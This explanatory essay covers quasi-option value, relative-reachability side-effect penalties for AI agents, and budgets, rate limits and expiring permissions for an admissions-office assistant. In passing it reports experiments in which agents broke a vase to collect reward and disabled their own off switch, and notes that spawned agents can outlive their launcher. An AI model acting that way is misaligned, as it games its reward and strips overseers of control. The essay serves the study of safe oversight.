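Late discovery and growing dependence are both reasons to postpone an action that nobody can undo. Economists can calculate how much a delay is worth using quasi-option value, which is the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision (OECD, *Quasi-option value*). Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, developed the idea in 1974 for decisions such as whether to clear a forest.

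Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, expresses it as a difference between two ways of choosing. For a choice between keeping something and using it up later, it comes to:

quasi-option value = E[max(keep, use)] − max(E[keep], E[use])

E is the expected value, the average weighted by probability. The first term is the value of waiting to see what happens and then choosing the better option. The second is the value of deciding now, based on averages, what to do later. The difference can't be negative, and it doesn't depend on a dislike of risk.

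Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gives an example with two periods. A project costs 1, can't be undone once started, and then pays either 2 or 0 with equal probability, so its expected profit today is zero. A decision-maker who waits one period learns which payoff is coming, invests only if it is 2, and makes a profit of 1 half the time. If a profit in the next period is worth 90% of the same profit today, waiting is worth 0.45.

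The admissions office could reason the same way about deleting withdrawn applicants' files. Suppose deletion now saves 10 in storage and privacy risk, but there is a 5% chance of an appeal in which a missing file would cost the university 100. In a year, the office will know whether an appeal is coming, but by then deletion will save only 8.

- **Delete now:** 10 − 5% × 100 = 5
- **Decide now to delete in a year, whatever happens:** 8 − 5% × 100 = 3
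- **Wait a year and delete only if there is no appeal:** 95% × 8 = 7.6

Waiting is better than deleting the files now, even though deleting now has a positive expected value. Waiting is worth 7.6 and deleting now is worth 3, so the quasi-option value is 4.6. If storing the files for the extra year were so risky that deleting them afterwards would save only 5, waiting would be worth 4.75, and the office should delete them now.

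Traeger also shows that acting immediately can be right. If the project pays 4 instead of 2 in the good case, investing at once is better when the next period's profits are worth less than two-thirds of today's.

The OECD points out that delay has no quasi-option value if nobody learns from it. Delay can also cause damage, as with climate change. Estimates of quasi-option value vary widely. In one study of Costa Rican forests, it mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. In a survey of 158 people about water quality in an Iowa lake, the value they placed on keeping the chance to learn more was over 75% of what they would pay for the improvement. An office will rarely have good enough numbers to calculate this value, but it can at least ask what it expects to learn by waiting and who will check.

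### Measuring which options an action removes

Researchers have also tried to make an AI system itself keep options open. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied agents that learn by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. An agent that gets a reward for crossing a room quickly may knock over a vase, because nothing in the reward mentions vases. Their solution subtracts a penalty from the reward for every situation that the agent has made harder or impossible to reach:

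d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here *s* is the current state of the world, and *s′* is the baseline, the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing. *S* is the set of all possible states, |*S*| is their number, and the sum runs over every state *x* in *S*. *R*(*s*; *x*) measures how easily the agent can get from *s* to *x*. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the agent can get there and 0 if it can't. The penalty is therefore the average loss of reachability, and gains don't offset losses.

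Suppose an agent can delete three files that nobody can restore. Each file either exists or doesn't, so there are eight possible states, all reachable at the start. Deleting one file makes four of them unreachable, for a penalty of 4/8, or 0.5. Deleting two raises the penalty to 0.75, and deleting all three raises it to 0.875.

Each deletion raises the penalty by less than the one before. The first adds 0.5 and the tenth would add only about 0.001. The penalty is noticeably higher for several deletions than for one, but it would be a poor way to stop an agent that has already deleted a hundred files from deleting another. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, and suitable weights could reduce this problem.

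The choice of baseline is also difficult. Krakovna and colleagues tested several in small grid worlds:

- **The state at the start:** the agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a person from eating it, because eating is irreversible.
- **The state if the agent had never acted:** some agents rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected the reward and then put it back to break, because the vase would have broken without them.
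- **The state if the agent had skipped only its latest action:** this avoided both problems. But a simple comparison misses delayed harm, such as putting a vase on a belt that will later drop it. The researchers therefore also simulated what would happen next if the agent did nothing more.

With the last baseline, relative reachability produced the desired behaviour in all three main tests. In a separate test with the "never acted" baseline, agents penalised only for lost options disabled their off switch.

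Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that calculating the penalty exactly is impractical beyond simple grid worlds, because the method compares every pair of states. The method also needs a way to predict what would happen if the agent did nothing. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, add that doing nothing isn't always safe, for example when the agent is driving a car. In a world where small actions have large and unpredictable effects, an agent may avoid the penalty by never acting. If the designer lowers the penalty to get the agent to act, the penalty may no longer prevent harm. Such penalties also measure the size of a change better than whether the change is good or bad.

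A penalty can discourage an agent from preventing harm. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that leaves the front door open on its way to the shop, and the wind knocks over a vase. With the last baseline, the agent gets the penalty when it opens the door, and closing the door afterwards doesn't remove the penalty.

Nobody can list all the possible states of an admissions office, so relative reachability can't supply a permission rule for its assistant. But it does suggest a useful question for a monthly review: what could the office do a month ago that it can't do now?

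### What the remedies cost

Organisations have more practical ways to limit harm that builds up. Each has a cost, and none covers every mechanism.

| Remedy | What it limits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative budget | The total number or value of actions in a period | Stops legitimate work at busy times |
| Rate limit | How fast errors can multiply | Slows bulk work, and doesn't cap the total |
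| Session-level tracking | Harmful combinations of steps in one session | More approval requests, and no protection across sessions |
| Holding period | Harm from errors that someone notices during the delay | Slower results and longer storage of sensitive data |
| Staged rollout | The number of people an early mistake can affect | Delays the benefits and needs close supervision |
| Expiring grant | Permissions that outlast the reason for them | Interrupts work and adds renewals |

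Suppose a cumulative budget lets the assistant make 50 status changes before an officer has to look at the results. At an error rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one error is about 5% in one batch and 63% over 20 batches. The budget ensures that a misunderstanding affects at most 50 people before someone has a chance to notice, but it doesn't make errors rarer.

A budget should apply to the principal rather than to each agent, or ten agents could each use the full amount. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people, so a limit on each agent there would do little to limit each person's total.

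**Rate limits.** A limit of ten deletions an hour still allows 620 between six on Friday evening and eight on Monday morning. Rate limits work best when someone is watching, or when combined with a cap on the total. Reid and colleagues also recommend circuit breakers, which slow or pause agents automatically when activity passes a threshold, though they acknowledge that thresholds are hard to set. An admissions office sends far more letters in decision week than in August, so a single threshold would be too strict for decision week or too loose for August.

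Waghmare and Sufi's session check covers a single session, but harm often builds up over weeks. Tracking it across sessions requires a permanent log that links each action to the agent and its principal, and that log may itself contain sensitive data.

If the median discovery time is 20 days, keeping backups for 90 days instead of 30 reduces the share of errors found too late from 35% to 4%. The office would then hold passports and medical certificates for two more months, which gives a thief more time to steal them and may conflict with a legal duty to delete them. It may be better to find errors sooner, for instance by sending officers a weekly list of deleted files.

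IMDA recommends introducing agents gradually and monitoring them after deployment, but a short trial reveals little about rare errors. If an assistant makes no mistakes in 300 actions, its true error rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that upper limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 actions without a mistake. A trial also has to last long enough for errors to be discovered. If the median error takes 20 days to discover, a two-week trial would reveal only 38% of the errors made on its first day.

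A permission that ends on a fixed date makes someone decide whether the agent still needs it. Reid and colleagues recommend time limits for agents that start other agents, because the new agents may keep running after someone stops the one that launched them. The software should keep checking permissions during a task, so that the agent has to stop if the organisation withdraws one partway through. Expiry doesn't undo anything the agent has already done, and busy people may renew a permission as carelessly as they approve a tool call.

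### Limits for the admissions office

The office can use its existing records to limit what the assistant does. If 37 applicants withdrew this month, the assistant should delete 37 files, and a program can compare the two numbers. This limit changes with the workload, so the office doesn't have to guess at a threshold.

| Action | Limit on the total | Review or expiry |
|---|---|---|
| Search the course catalogue | An hourly limit to avoid overloading the website | None |
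| Summarise a file for one officer | No more files than the officer has to review | Officers summarise one file in 20 themselves |
| Change an applicant's status | No more changes than decisions recorded that day | Permission ends with the admissions season |
| E-mail a decision to an applicant | One letter for each recorded decision | An officer checks the day's total before going home |
| Publish a notice on the website | None, because an officer edits every notice | Every notice has a date on which it comes down |
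| Delete withdrawn applicants' files | No more files than recorded withdrawals | Files stay recoverable for 60 days, and officers get a weekly list of deletions |

These totals won't reveal summaries that are slightly unfair to one group. To find those, the office has to compare many summaries at once. For example, officers could score a sample of files without seeing the assistant's version, then check whether the differences follow a pattern by school or region.
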